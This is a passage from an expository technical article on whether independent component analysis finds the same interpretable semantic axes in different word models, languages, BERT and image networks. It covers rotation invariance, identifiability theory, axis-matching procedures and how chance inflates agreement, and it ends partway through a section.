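# Whether independent semantic axes are shared across neural networks, languages and modalities

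## What it means for two models to share an axis

An *embedding* is the list of numbers by which a neural network represents a word, a sentence or an image. Networks compute only with numbers, so a language model must first replace the word "ferrari" with such a list, and an image network does the same with a photograph. Small word models commonly use 300 numbers per word, while the base version of BERT, a language model from Google, uses 768. Training adjusts the numbers until the network does its task well, and as a side effect words with related meanings end up with similar lists. Each list can be read as the coordinates of a point. With 300 numbers per word, a vocabulary of 50,000 words becomes a cloud of 50,000 points in a space of 300 dimensions, with "ferrari" closer to "car" than to "noodles".

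An *axis* is a direction in that space, and an item's *score* on the axis is how far its point lies in that direction. A model's own coordinates are its *native axes*, and each one corresponds to the activity of a single unit, or neuron. In word models, these axes rarely have an obvious meaning, but an analyst can choose other directions and compute scores on those instead.

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, chose their axes by independent component analysis (ICA), a statistical method that looks for axes whose scores are as independent of one another as possible. Many of the axes were easy to interpret. The top words on one were "cars", "car" and "ferrari", and on another "dishes", "meat" and "noodles". A few axes were enough to roughly describe a word. For example, "ferrari" scored high on *cars* and *italian*, "kurosawa"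 on *film* and *japanese*, and "sushi" on *japanese* and *dishes*. They then ran the same analysis separately on seven languages, on BERT and on several image networks, and reported finding largely the same axes each time. Judging that result requires a definition of "the same axes", because the same cloud of points can be described using any number of different sets of axes.

### Turning the axes

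The table below keeps only two axes, *cars* and *italian*, and three words. The words and axes come from Yamagiwa and colleagues, who show the scores as shades in a heatmap; the numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. (Fellini, a film director, would also score high on *film*, which two dimensions leave no room for.)

| Word | Score on *cars* | Score on *italian* | First axis after turning | Second axis after turning |
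|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 5 | 0 | 3 | −4 |
| ferrari | 5 | 5 | 7 | −1 |
| fellini | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The two right-hand columns result from turning the pair of axes by about 53 degrees while leaving the points where they are. The new first score is 0.6 times the *cars* score plus 0.8 times the *italian* score; the new second score is −0.8 times the *cars* score plus 0.6 times the *italian* score. All six scores change, but the distances between the points stay the same. Before the turn, "car" and "ferrari" differ by 0 on one axis and 5 on the other, a distance of 5. Afterwards they differ by 4 and 3, and √(16 + 9) is again 5. "Car" and "fellini" are about 7.07 apart both times. The new scores are harder to interpret, however. The left-hand columns make it easy to see what kind of thing a ferrari is, while on the right it scores 7 on an axis where "fellini" scores 4 and "car" scores 3,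 and that axis has no obvious name.

The same holds in any number of dimensions. A rotation multiplies each embedding $z_i$, written as a row of numbers, by a matrix $R$ for which $RR^{\top}$ is the identity, so that

$$(z_i R)(z_j R)^{\top} = z_i R R^{\top} z_j^{\top} = z_i z_j^{\top}.$$

The quantity on the right is the inner product of two embeddings, which is the sum of the products of their scores on each axis. Distances and angles depend only on inner products, so a rotation doesn't change them. Any task that relies only on how similar two items are will therefore give the same result after a rotation.

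In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) broke down the similarity of "ultraviolet" and "light" in GloVe, a word model with 300 dimensions. After scaling every embedding to length one, they found that "ultraviolet" scores 0.535 and "light" 0.554 on an ICA axis they label *spectrum*. The product of these scores is 0.296. Adding up such products over all 300 axes gives the overall similarity, 0.485, so this one axis supplies about three fifths of the total. They repeated the sum with axes from principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that finds the directions in which the data spread most. Here the two sets of axes differ only by a rotation, so the total was again 0.485. But no single PCA axis contributed nearly as much, and the similarity was spread over many axes that had no clear meaning.

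### Three claims that are easy to run together

Suppose now that the left-hand columns of the table come from model A and the right-hand columns from model B. The two have every distance in common, which is what *shared geometry* means. They do not have *shared axes*: no reordering of B's two axes, and no flipping of their signs, turns B's scores into A's. (Order and sign carry no information, so everyone in this literature allows for both.)

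Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, write the difference down compactly. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the scores of two equally large networks on the same items, one row per item and one column per axis. Then compare

$$\min_{Q}\ \lVert X - YQ\rVert \quad\text{and}\quad \min_{P}\ \lVert X - YP\rVert ,$$

where $Q$ may be any rotation or reflection and $P$ may only reorder the columns. For models A and B the left-hand distance is zero and the right-hand one is not. Since a reordering is itself a special case of a rotation or reflection, networks that match axis by axis also match in geometry, and the reverse fails. Khosla and Williams point out that the popular similarity measures, representational similarity analysis and centred kernel alignment among them, ignore rotations by design. A high value on one of these therefore says nothing about axes at all.

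The claim that two models represent things the same way can be about geometry only, and a good deal of evidence supports that version. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, an overview from 2026, collects studies that found similar representations across random starting points, widths, architectures, training objectives and even between vision and language. The similarity grows as models get larger and better, and the Platonic Representation Hypothesis extrapolates this trend to a single common representation. But the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, notes that recent work has found such results fragile. The claim of shared geometry would be undermined if close neighbours in one model were regularly far apart in the other, so that the measured similarity was no higher than when the items were paired at random.

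Yamagiwa and colleagues claimed more specifically in 2023 that analysing each model's data separately yields the same axes. They ran ICA on English word vectors alone and on Spanish word vectors alone, then used a dictionary to check whether the scores on an English axis rise and fall with the scores on some Spanish axis. This can work because the cloud of points has long spikes, such as one for words about cars and another for Italian things, and the spikes turn with the cloud. Given a full vocabulary instead of three words, ICA could in principle recover *cars* and *italian* from model B too, however hard B's own coordinates are to interpret.

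Two models can have similar geometry without sharing axes. If their clouds had exactly the same shape, any method with a single definite answer would find the same axes in both. (ICA rescales each cloud before it starts, so the shapes that matter are those of the rescaled clouds.) But real models match only roughly, and a rough match of distances allows the spikes to point in different directions. The claim that separately found axes match therefore needs its own test. It would fail if the matched axes correlated no better than axes matched the same way on scrambled word pairs, if a second run on the same model produced different axes, or if the scores followed a bell curve in every direction, leaving no spikes for ICA to find.

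The most demanding claim concerns the native axes. It says that the models line up neuron by neuron, with no analysis beforehand except to work out which neuron goes with which. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, describe a clean test. Match each unit of one model to its most correlated unit in another, note how well the pairs correlate on fresh sentences, then rotate one model's coordinates at random and do it all again. If the correlation is as high after the rotation as before, the native axes are arbitrary, and a neuron is no better a unit of analysis than a random direction. (They found a drop that was small but very consistent.)

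In some layers, the direction of the coordinate axes affects what a network computes. Barez and colleagues explain that the hidden layers of a transformer's feed-forward blocks apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. A common choice sets negative numbers to zero. In the table, "car" would pass through such a step unchanged in model A, as (5, 0), while in model B it would go in as (3, −4) and come out as (3, 0). This step changes the distances that the rotation had preserved. Rotation should matter less in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a transformer adds its output, because no operation of this kind singles out the individual coordinates there.

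Models can pass one of these tests and fail another. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), the features of two training runs line up after a suitable rotation of one run but disagree as literal directions without it, so the runs share geometry but not native axes. Success with ICA provides no evidence about neurons, because ICA would find the same spikes even after a random rotation scrambled the model's native coordinates.

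### Why the question matters

Interpretability researchers spend most of their effort working out what particular directions or neurons represent. If models share axes, some of that work carries over to the next model. If they share only a geometry, researchers must either work out the labels again for each model or estimate a rotation that maps them across. If native axes are arbitrary, researchers who study single neurons are studying the wrong objects.

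*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) states the wider idea, the *universality hypothesis*, as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." In that paper, a feature is a direction in a layer, often a single neuron, and a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. If the strongest form of the hypothesis were true, Olah and colleagues wrote, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Olah and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal. It was mainly that curve detectors and a few other low-level features recurred in different image networks.

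Barez and colleagues now distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. Under weak universality, models arrive at similar algorithms, possibly using different internal codes. Under strong universality, the internal representations themselves converge. They consider the strong version less well supported, but even the weak version is disputed for very simple tasks. One group reported that networks trained on identical modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) learn entirely different circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues in response that universality may hold there. Shared axes would be evidence that representations converge, but they would not show that two models compute in the same way.

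### Shared, readable, used

An axis that recurs across models does not necessarily mean anything, and even if it does, the models may not use it.

De Varda and colleagues stress that showing an axis recurs across models requires no notion of meaning, only scores from two models on the same items. In most of their models, the first token of a sentence (a token is a word or piece of a word) and sometimes the last had activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Until the researchers removed those tokens, they inflated the agreement between models for reasons that had little to do with what the sentences said. Two axes can also correlate highly while representing different things. Olah and colleagues give the example of a detector for fur texture in one network and a detector for dog bodies in another, which would respond to many of the same pictures.

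A feature can have a good label even in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models of up to about seven billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A language model then wrote an explanation of each sampled feature, and the researchers measured how well the explanation predicted where in a text the feature was active. In many settings, the random copies scored about as well as the trained models. However, their features tended to be simpler, often responding to one particular token, and did not grow more abstract in later layers as those of the trained models did.

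Conversely, neurons can be useful to a network without having a single clean meaning. InceptionV1, the image network that Olah and colleagues studied most closely, has a neuron for cars in one layer, but the next layer spreads the car signal over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still recover the signal as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

To find out whether a model uses an axis, one has to change the scores on it and see whether the output changes as the axis's label predicts. Barez and colleagues make this distinction for probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a property off a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the model encodes the property, but not that the model uses it. Likewise, a clear label and a close match in another model don't show that a model uses an ICA axis, because both come from looking at scores without changing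 them. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) accordingly studies recurrence and effect separately, first identifying which neurons recur across five separately trained models and then examining what those neurons do to the output.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows that two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough to solve exactly, can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with similar representations. But networks that keep working when noise disturbs their weights have much less freedom in their representations, which have to be specific to the task. If something similar is true of large models, shared representations might reflect a pressure towards robust solutions, as well as the fact that the models do the same job.

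## How independent component analysis finds axes in one model

ICA comes from signal processing, where the standard illustration is the cocktail-party problem. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, describe a room in which two microphones record two people speaking at the same time. Each recording is a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on where the microphones are. The task is to recover the separate voices from the recordings without knowing the weights. For voices and most other natural signals, it is enough to assume that the signals are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one at any instant gives no information about the value of the other.

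In a model, words take the place of instants, and the model's 300 coordinates take the place of microphones. Each coordinate has a value for every word in the vocabulary. The voices, which statisticians call *sources*, would be scores on axes such as *cars* and *italian*. We know that the room contains two speakers, but it is only a hypothesis that a model's embeddings are mixtures of independent sources, and ICA returns 300 axes whether or not the hypothesis is true.

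### Centring and whitening

The embeddings form a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows, one per item, and $d$ columns, one per dimension. The first step is to subtract each column's mean, so that the cloud of points sits around zero. The second is *whitening*, which multiplies $X$ by a matrix $A$ chosen so that the new columns all have variance one and are uncorrelated:

$$Z = XA, \qquad \tfrac{1}{n} Z^{\top} Z = I .$$

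PCA gives a suitable $A$. Rotating the data onto the perpendicular PCA directions and dividing each new coordinate by its standard deviation gives $Z$. This makes a cigar-shaped cloud of data points equally wide in every direction.

Whitening uses up everything that variances and correlations can contribute. If $R$ is any rotation, then

$$\tfrac{1}{n}(ZR)^{\top}(ZR) = R^{\top}R = I ,$$

so the turned cloud is exactly as white as before. PCA works only with variances and correlations, and after whitening these give it no reason to prefer one rotation to another. The search for the sources has become smaller, though. As Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, points out, an unknown mixing matrix has $d^2$ free numbers, while a rotation has only $d(d-1)/2$. In 300 dimensions that is 44,850 instead of 90,000.

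### Turning the cloud

The last step is to find the rotation (or reflection) $R$ that makes the columns of $S = ZR$ as independent as possible. FastICA, the program that Yamagiwa and colleagues used, does this indirectly, by choosing $R$ so that the scores in each column are as far as possible from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). This method relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that a sum of independent quantities tends to be closer to Gaussian than the quantities themselves. A mixture of sources should therefore look more Gaussian than a pure source.

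One measure of non-Gaussianity is *excess kurtosis*. For scores $y$ with mean zero and variance one it equals $E(y^4) - 3$, where $E$ stands for the average. It is zero for a Gaussian and usually positive for distributions with a sharp peak and long tails. Take two independent sources $s_1$ and $s_2$ that both follow a Laplace distribution, which has this peaked shape and an excess kurtosis of 3. Turning the axes by an angle $\theta$ gives the coordinates

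$$y_1 = s_1\cos\theta + s_2\sin\theta, \qquad y_2 = -s_1\sin\theta + s_2\cos\theta .$$

The kurtosis of such a sum is the total of each source's kurtosis multiplied by the fourth power of its weight. Here it is $3(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta)$ for both coordinates.

| Angle | Variance of each coordinate | Covariance | Excess kurtosis of each coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 15° | 1 | 0 | 2.63 |
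| 30° | 1 | 0 | 1.88 |
| 45° | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 90° | 1 | 0 | 3 |

At 45 degrees both weights have size $1/\sqrt{2}$, whose fourth power is 1/4, so the kurtosis is (3 + 3)/4 = 1.5. The variance is still 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and the two coordinates are still uncorrelated. PCA uses only the two middle columns, which are the same in every row, so it cannot tell the angles apart. The last column peaks exactly where the coordinates coincide with the sources. This includes 90 degrees, where the sources have swapped places and one has changed sign. With two Gaussian sources the last column would be zero in every row. No other measure could identify the sources either, because a round Gaussian cloud looks the same from every direction.

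Kurtosis is convenient for worked examples but risky on real data, because of the fourth power. A single word with a score of 10 contributes 10,000 to the sum, enough to drag an axis towards itself. Hyvärinen, in *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis*, showed that almost any error function can take its place, including functions that outliers barely affect. Yamagiwa and colleagues used FastICA's default, $G(x) = \log\cosh x$, which is only about 9.3 at $x = 10$. For a column of scores $s$, the program maximises

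$$\bigl\{E[G(s)] - E[G(\nu)]\bigr\}^2 ,$$

where $\nu$ is a standard Gaussian, for which the average of $G$ is about 0.375. FastICA improves $R$ step by step until the result stops changing. Different starting points can lead to different answers, so careful analysts compare several runs, for instance with a tool called Icasso.

Yamagiwa and colleagues chose the sign and order of the axes by convention. They flipped axes where needed to make each one's skewness, $E(s^3)$, positive, which puts the long tail on the positive side, and then sorted the axes from most to least skewed. An axis's number therefore shows only its rank by skewness. For example, *dishes* is axis 16 and *cars* is axis 26 because scores on the *dishes* axis are more skewed.

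### When there is only one answer

Comon proved in 1994 that, under certain conditions, only one set of axes is independent. If many sets were equally independent, the procedure would be of little use for comparing models. Suppose the data have the form $X = SM$, where the columns of $S$ are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian, none is constant, and the mixing matrix $M$ is invertible. Then any other way of writing the data as an invertible mixture of independent sources uses the same sources, up to order, sign and scale. If every source must have variance one, only order and sign can differ.

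*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) contains a short proof for smooth distributions. If the sources are independent, the density of the cloud is a product of one function per source, so its logarithm is a sum in which each term involves only one source. The matrix of second derivatives of this sum is therefore diagonal. If a rotated set of coordinates is also independent, its matrix of second derivatives must be diagonal too, so the rotation has to turn one diagonal matrix into another. When the diagonal entries all differ, only a reordering of the axes with some changes of sign can do that. The entry for a non-Gaussian source varies from point to point, so there are points where all the entries differ. Two whitened Gaussian sources, however, have the same constant entry, so the proof does not rule out rotations that mix them.

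That is why the theorem allows one Gaussian source but not two. With two, an analyst can rotate the axes freely within the plane the two sources span. If a few sources were Gaussian, the method could still find the axes of the non-Gaussian ones.

### From one model to two

The theorem leads directly to a prediction about separately trained models. Suppose two models mix the same sources in different ways:

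$$X_1 = S M_1, \qquad X_2 = S M_2 .$$

ICA on $X_1$ alone must return the columns of $S$, up to order and sign, and so must ICA on $X_2$ alone. The two analyses therefore find the same axes, although neither uses any information about the other model. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) states the theorem for this use, in which an analyst transforms the embeddings of an already trained network.

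ICA can find the same axes in two models even when $M_1$ and $M_2$ are very different. For example, one model might stretch the *cars* direction tenfold and squeeze the *italian* direction, so that distances between raw embeddings differ greatly between the models. Whitening undoes this scaling, after which both sets of embeddings are rotations of $S$. Shared sources therefore imply that the whitened embeddings have the same geometry.

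ICA depends only on how the points are distributed, so it can find the same axes in two models that use different items. For example, one model can have a Spanish vocabulary and the other an English one, provided that the words in both have the same distribution of scores on the sources. A drawback is that the axes also depend on which items an analyst includes and how often each one is counted.

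All of this is a prediction about idealised models, and how far it carries over depends on how nearly real embeddings meet the conditions.

### Do embeddings meet the conditions?

An invertible mixing matrix requires as many sources as dimensions. Yamagiwa and colleagues list this among their limitations, since a linear transformation of 300 coordinates can't produce more than 300 axes, and a language may well have more themes than that. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) shows that when there are more sources than dimensions, the data still determine the direction of every source, provided that no source is Gaussian and no two lie along the same line. But a rotation can't line up with more directions than it has axes. Ordinary ICA would return some of the directions or axes that fall between them, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that two models would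 yield the same selection. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limit because their dictionaries can be much larger than the number of dimensions. Models of different widths also can't match all their axes one to one. BERT yields 468 more axes than a typical word model, so at least that many have no match.

Non-Gaussianity is the easiest condition to check. In vectors from fastText, a word model, Yamagiwa and colleagues found positive excess kurtosis on every ICA axis in all seven languages. The median was about 30 in English and 12 in Chinese, the lowest of the seven. For comparison, the Laplace distribution has an excess kurtosis of 3. The English mean was 130, far above the median, so a few words must have very large scores on some axes.

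PCA axes and the model's own coordinates looked much closer to Gaussian, but that isn't evidence against spikes, which have to be searched for. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) discusses a theorem by Diaconis and Freedman that most directions through a high-dimensional cloud of points show a nearly Gaussian distribution, whatever the structure of the data, if the points have similar lengths and are nearly at right angles to one another.

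A search over enough directions will find some that look interesting by accident. *Projection pursuit in high dimensions* (Bickel, Kur and Nadler, 2018) works out what such a search can find in pure Gaussian noise. If the dimensions vastly outnumber the samples, it can find a direction that imitates any chosen distribution. If the ratio of dimensions to samples stays fixed above zero, it can still find some non-Gaussian shapes. Every direction looks Gaussian only when the ratio shrinks towards zero. The paper names ICA as one of the methods affected.

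Yamagiwa and colleagues anticipated this worry. Their fastText data had 300 dimensions and 50,000 words per language, and they consider this ratio of dimensions to words, 0.006, small enough to make accidental structure unlikely. They add that chance would be unlikely to produce the same axes in several languages.

The reply is mostly convincing, though some measures are more sensitive to noise than others even when the ratio is small. If the data were pure noise, with 50,000 words in 300 dimensions, an axis pointed straight at any one word would give that word a score equal to its distance from the centre, about √300 ≈ 17.3. The fourth power of that score is 90,000, which, averaged over 50,000 words, adds 1.8 to the kurtosis, more than half the difference between a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution. The same word adds only about 0.0003 to the average of log cosh, so pointing an axis at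 it barely improves FastICA's objective. The kurtosis values of 12 and 30 are far too large for this effect to explain. The number of dimensions searched matters more when data are scarcer, and *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) gives a finite-sample bound in terms of that number.

### The dependence that remains

Independence is the condition that embeddings clearly fail. Whitening guarantees that $E(s_i s_j) = 0$ for every pair of axes, but independent axes would also satisfy

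$$E(s_i^2 s_j^2) = E(s_i^2)\,E(s_j^2) = 1 .$$

In the Laplace example, this quantity is 1 for the sources and 2.5 after the 45-degree turn, although the correlation is zero both times. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024) reports it for pairs of ICA axes from 300-dimensional word vectors. The value is 1.93 for *dishes* and *beer* and 2.32 for *dna* and *acid*, but 0.99 for *dishes* and an axis whose top words include "statesman" and "philosopher". The high values come from words that belong to both themes. For example, "ribose" and "deoxyribose" score high on both *dna* and *acid*, and "demeter" and "hephaestus" score high on both *greek* and *goddess*.

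To test whether this dependence follows meaning in general, Oyama and colleagues took the 100 most skewed axes and used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to compare lists of top words. It rated an axis as more closely related to its most dependent axis in 69% of comparisons, and to a weakly dependent axis in 27%. For the fifth most dependent axis, the figures were 56.5% and 40.5%. Linking strongly dependent axes into a tree also produced sensible branches, such as one with *spacecraft*, *aircraft* and *ship*.

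Running FastICA for longer would not remove this dependence, because no linear transformation makes all the axes independent. Comon's theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to these word vectors, so it can't guarantee that two models will yield the same axes.

ICA would fail much more badly on a round Gaussian cloud in which each point had been moved towards or away from the centre by a random factor. Every direction would have equally long tails, so FastICA would still return a full set of axes, but their directions would be arbitrary. In such a cloud $E(s_i^2 s_j^2)$ is well above 1 for every pair of axes, so the value of 0.99 for *dishes* and *statesman* rules it out. Word vectors seem to fall between this cloud and fully independent sources, with real spikes that overlap where their subjects do. An ICA axis is then better understood as the direction of a pronounced spike than as an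 independent source.

### How readable the axes are

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested the readability of the axes on skip-gram vectors, which a small network learns by predicting the words that occur near each word. They trained 300-dimensional vectors on text8, a collection of 17 million words of English, and dropped the rarest words. They then sampled words in proportion to their frequency and added more until they had 30,000 different ones, which filled 115,058 rows because common words appeared many times. (They chose this weighting because ICA did well with it on the analogy and similarity tasks described below, so it may flatter ICA a little.)

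They compared ICA's axes with those from PCA, ZCA and varimax for the same whitened vectors. ZCA is a form of whitening that stays as close as possible to the model's own coordinates, and varimax is an older rotation method from factor analysis. The four sets of axes differ only by a rotation.

Their test of readability was a version of the word-intrusion task. For each axis they took the five top words and added an intruder, drawn at random from words that score in the lower half on that axis but in the top tenth on some other. If the top words are "windows", "microsoft", "linux", "unix" and "os", for example, then "hamster" stands out. The score, called DistRatio, is

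$$\text{DistRatio} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{a=1}^{d} \frac{\text{average distance from the intruder to the top words of axis } a}{\text{average distance among the top words of axis } a} .$$

A value of 1 means that the intruder is no further from the top words than they are from one another. The table also gives results for an analogy task that used only some of each vector's scores.

| Axes | DistRatio | Analogies, 1 score kept | Analogies, 10 kept | Analogies, 100 kept | Analogies, all 300 |
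|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 1.57 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Varimax | 1.26 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| PCA | 1.13 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| ZCA | 1.04 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

ICA scores well ahead on DistRatio, and running it longer makes little difference. The value was 1.42 after 100 iterations and 1.55 after 10,000. But the test measures distances between the vectors themselves, without human judgments of the words, and this somewhat favors ICA. ICA tends to pick axes on which a few words have very high scores. The top words share a high score that the intruder lacks, so the intruder is bound to be some distance from them. DistRatio is therefore stronger evidence that the top words form a tight group in the model's space than that a reader could name the group.

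The formula that Yamagiwa and colleagues give implies that varimax on whitened data is almost exactly equivalent to maximising the total kurtosis of the axes. This makes varimax a kind of ICA that uses the fourth power in place of log cosh. If the vectors were mixtures of independent sources with positive kurtosis, both methods should find the same axes, given enough data. They evidently found different ones, perhaps because of outliers, remaining dependence between the sources, or an optimisation that stopped too early. Whatever the cause, the axes depend to some extent on the measure of non-Gaussianity, so comparisons between models ought to use the same measure for each.

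Analogy tests also support ICA, and they don't rely on distances between top words. For an analogy such as "athens is to greece as oslo is to norway", the test adds and subtracts the vectors of the first three words and counts a success if the fourth is among the ten words nearest to the result. Yamagiwa and colleagues kept only the $k$ scores with the largest absolute values for each word and set the rest to zero. With all 300 scores, the methods tie because their vectors are rotations of one another. With ten, ICA keeps about two thirds of the full accuracy and varimax one third. On word similarity, measured by rank correlation with human ratings, ICA reaches 0.36 and varimax 0.27 with ten scores, compared with 0.45 with all 300.

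Accuracy varies widely around the average, depending on the kind of analogy. Keeping only ten ICA scores per word lowers it from 0.97 to 0.90 on the capitals of common countries, from 0.40 to 0.17 on past tenses, and from 0.14 to 0.01 on opposites. A few axes capture much of what a word is about, but they seem to capture much less of its grammar.

Some axes have no subject matter. Oyama and colleagues extracted an axis, number 57, whose top words are "s", "and", "was", "in" and "by", and words' scores on it correlate with their frequency in the corpus. Yamagiwa and colleagues saw no pronounced effect of frequency on their ICA axes, perhaps because they had left out the rarest words. Every language has common and rare words, so a frequency axis could appear in many languages without representing a shared meaning.

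## How axes are matched across models, and how much agreement chance produces

ICA yields 300 axes from English word vectors and another 300 from Spanish word vectors. Matching the two sets requires *paired items*, such as words and their translations, because the axes are numbered only by skewness, not by meaning. If an English axis and a Spanish axis both concern food, English words with high scores on the first should have Spanish translations with high scores on the second.

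### The matching procedure

Yamagiwa and colleagues used essentially the same procedure for all their comparisons. For English and Spanish it runs as follows.

1. Choose the paired items. They took translation pairs from MUSE, a published set of bilingual dictionaries, and kept those whose two words were both among the 50,000 words they had analysed in each language. This left 11,965 pairs.
2. For English axis $i$ and Spanish axis $j$, correlate the scores of the English words with the scores of their translations. Doing this for every $i$ and $j$ fills a table of 300 × 300 = 90,000 correlations.
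3. Take the highest entry in the table and match the two axes it belongs to.
4. Remove that entry's row and column.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every axis has a partner.
6. Permute the columns, so that each Spanish axis stands in the same position as its English partner.

The long tail of every axis already points in the positive direction, so matching doesn't need to test sign flips. The dictionary is used only after ICA has fixed the axes, and matching can only change their order. Methods that use translation pairs to fit a rotation between two languages are more flexible, since in 300 dimensions they can adjust 44,850 parameters to rotate one language's embeddings towards the other's.

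When two models have different numbers of axes, the procedure stops once every axis in the smaller set has been matched. BERT, for example, has more axes than fastText.

When comparing more than two models, Yamagiwa and colleagues chose one as a reference and matched each of the others to it. For languages, they matched six others to English, averaged the six correlations for each English axis, and sorted the axes by this average. This method cannot find an axis that Chinese and Japanese share but English lacks.

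For images, the reference network was ViT-Base. Of its 768 axes, 276 had a partner in all four other networks. That number is hard to interpret because the procedure gives every axis of a smaller network some partner, however poor. Random matching would have left about 123 axes, so 276 is well above chance. But matching PCA axes instead left 292, so the count doesn't favour ICA.

Repeated items need some care. BERT produces a new embedding each time a word occurs, whereas fastText has one per word. A word that occurs $k$ times among the 100,000 BERT tokens therefore gives $k$ pairs, all with the same fastText scores, and very common words would dominate the correlations. Yamagiwa and colleagues gave each of these pairs a weight of $w = 1/k$, so that every word counts once in total. The correlation becomes

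$$r = \frac{\sum_p w_p (x_p - \bar{x})(y_p - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_p w_p (x_p - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_p w_p (y_p - \bar{y})^2}} ,$$

where $x_p$ and $y_p$ are the two scores of pair $p$, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are averages with the same weights.

### Greedy matching and its alternatives

Steps 3 to 5 are an example of *greedy* matching, which takes the best pair available at each step and never reconsiders it. This can be a poor way to match the lists as a whole. Suppose models A and B have two axes each, with these correlations:

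| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Greedy matching pairs A1 with B1 at 0.9, which leaves A2 with B2 at 0.1, for a total of 1.0. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, at 0.8 each, gives a total of 1.6. An *optimal one-to-one assignment* is the set of pairs with the highest total. With 300 axes there are too many possible assignments to try them all, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one quickly.

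Another option is to let each axis of A choose its best match in B even if another axis has already chosen it. Here A1 and A2 both choose B1, for a total of 1.7, and B2 remains unused. (The names vary. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, call this "semi-matching", while Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, call it "greedy", a word that here always means the one-to-one procedure above.)

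Best matches with repeats allowed can test whether a particular axis has a counterpart anywhere in the other model. They can't establish that two lists of axes correspond, since many axes of A might all match the same axis of B. Mahner and colleagues described each of 162 image networks by 50 dimensions and allowed repeats when matching them. On average, 43% of the candidate dimensions were not the best match for any dimension. Random matching would have left only about 36% unmatched, so the matches must have been concentrated on some of the dimensions.

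An optimal assignment uses every axis once, so its total measures how well the two lists correspond as wholes. It is the natural counterpart of the distance that Khosla and Williams minimise over reorderings. Individual pairs can still be misleading. Li, Yosinski and colleagues imagine one network that represents faces with six units and another that uses five. Five of the six may be matched well, but the sixth must be paired with a leftover unit that may have nothing to do with faces. A low correlation in an optimal assignment therefore doesn't show that the other network lacks the feature. The assignment can also separate two axes that are each other's best match, as it does with A1 and B1.

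Greedy matching always keeps such mutual best matches together, so it is a reasonable way to find the closest correspondences. It is less informative about the remaining pairs. In the example, A2 is paired with an axis it correlates with at 0.1, although it correlates at 0.8 with another axis in B.

The choice of method matters less for ICA axes than this example suggests. Whitening makes the axes within each model uncorrelated, and the squares of one axis's correlations with several uncorrelated axes cannot add up to more than 1. An ICA axis that correlates at 0.9 with one axis of another model can therefore reach at most $\sqrt{1 - 0.81} \approx 0.44$ with any other. The table breaks this rule, so it could describe neurons, which often correlate with one another, but not ICA axes. If the correlation between two ICA axes exceeds about 0.71, each must be the other's best match, and greedy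 matching will pair them. (The rule holds only approximately in practice, because Yamagiwa and colleagues whitened all 50,000 words but computed correlations on the words with translations.)

The matching method also made little difference to Mahner and colleagues' results, although their dimensions were not whitened. They scored each dimension by how consistently it recurred across networks, once allowing repeated matches and once using the Hungarian algorithm. The two rankings correlated at 0.978, and allowing repeats raised the scores by 0.012 on average.

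### How selection inflates agreement

All three methods look for high correlations, so they find some even when the two models have nothing in common. Take two unrelated axes whose scores have light tails, such as those of a bell curve. Their correlation on $n$ independent items will rarely be exactly zero. It varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the probability that it exceeds some value $t$ is roughly $e^{-nt^2/2}$. Among $m$ candidate axes, the expected number that exceed $t$ is then about $m e^{-nt^2/2}$. This falls to 1 at

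$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}} ,$$

which is therefore approximately the best correlation that chance produces. (It is a slight overestimate for the values of $m$ used here.) The first greedy match is the highest entry in the whole table, so for that one $m$ is the number of entries.

| Axes per model | Independent items | Best match for one axis | Highest entry in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 11,965 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
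| 300 | 4,991 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 768 | 627 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

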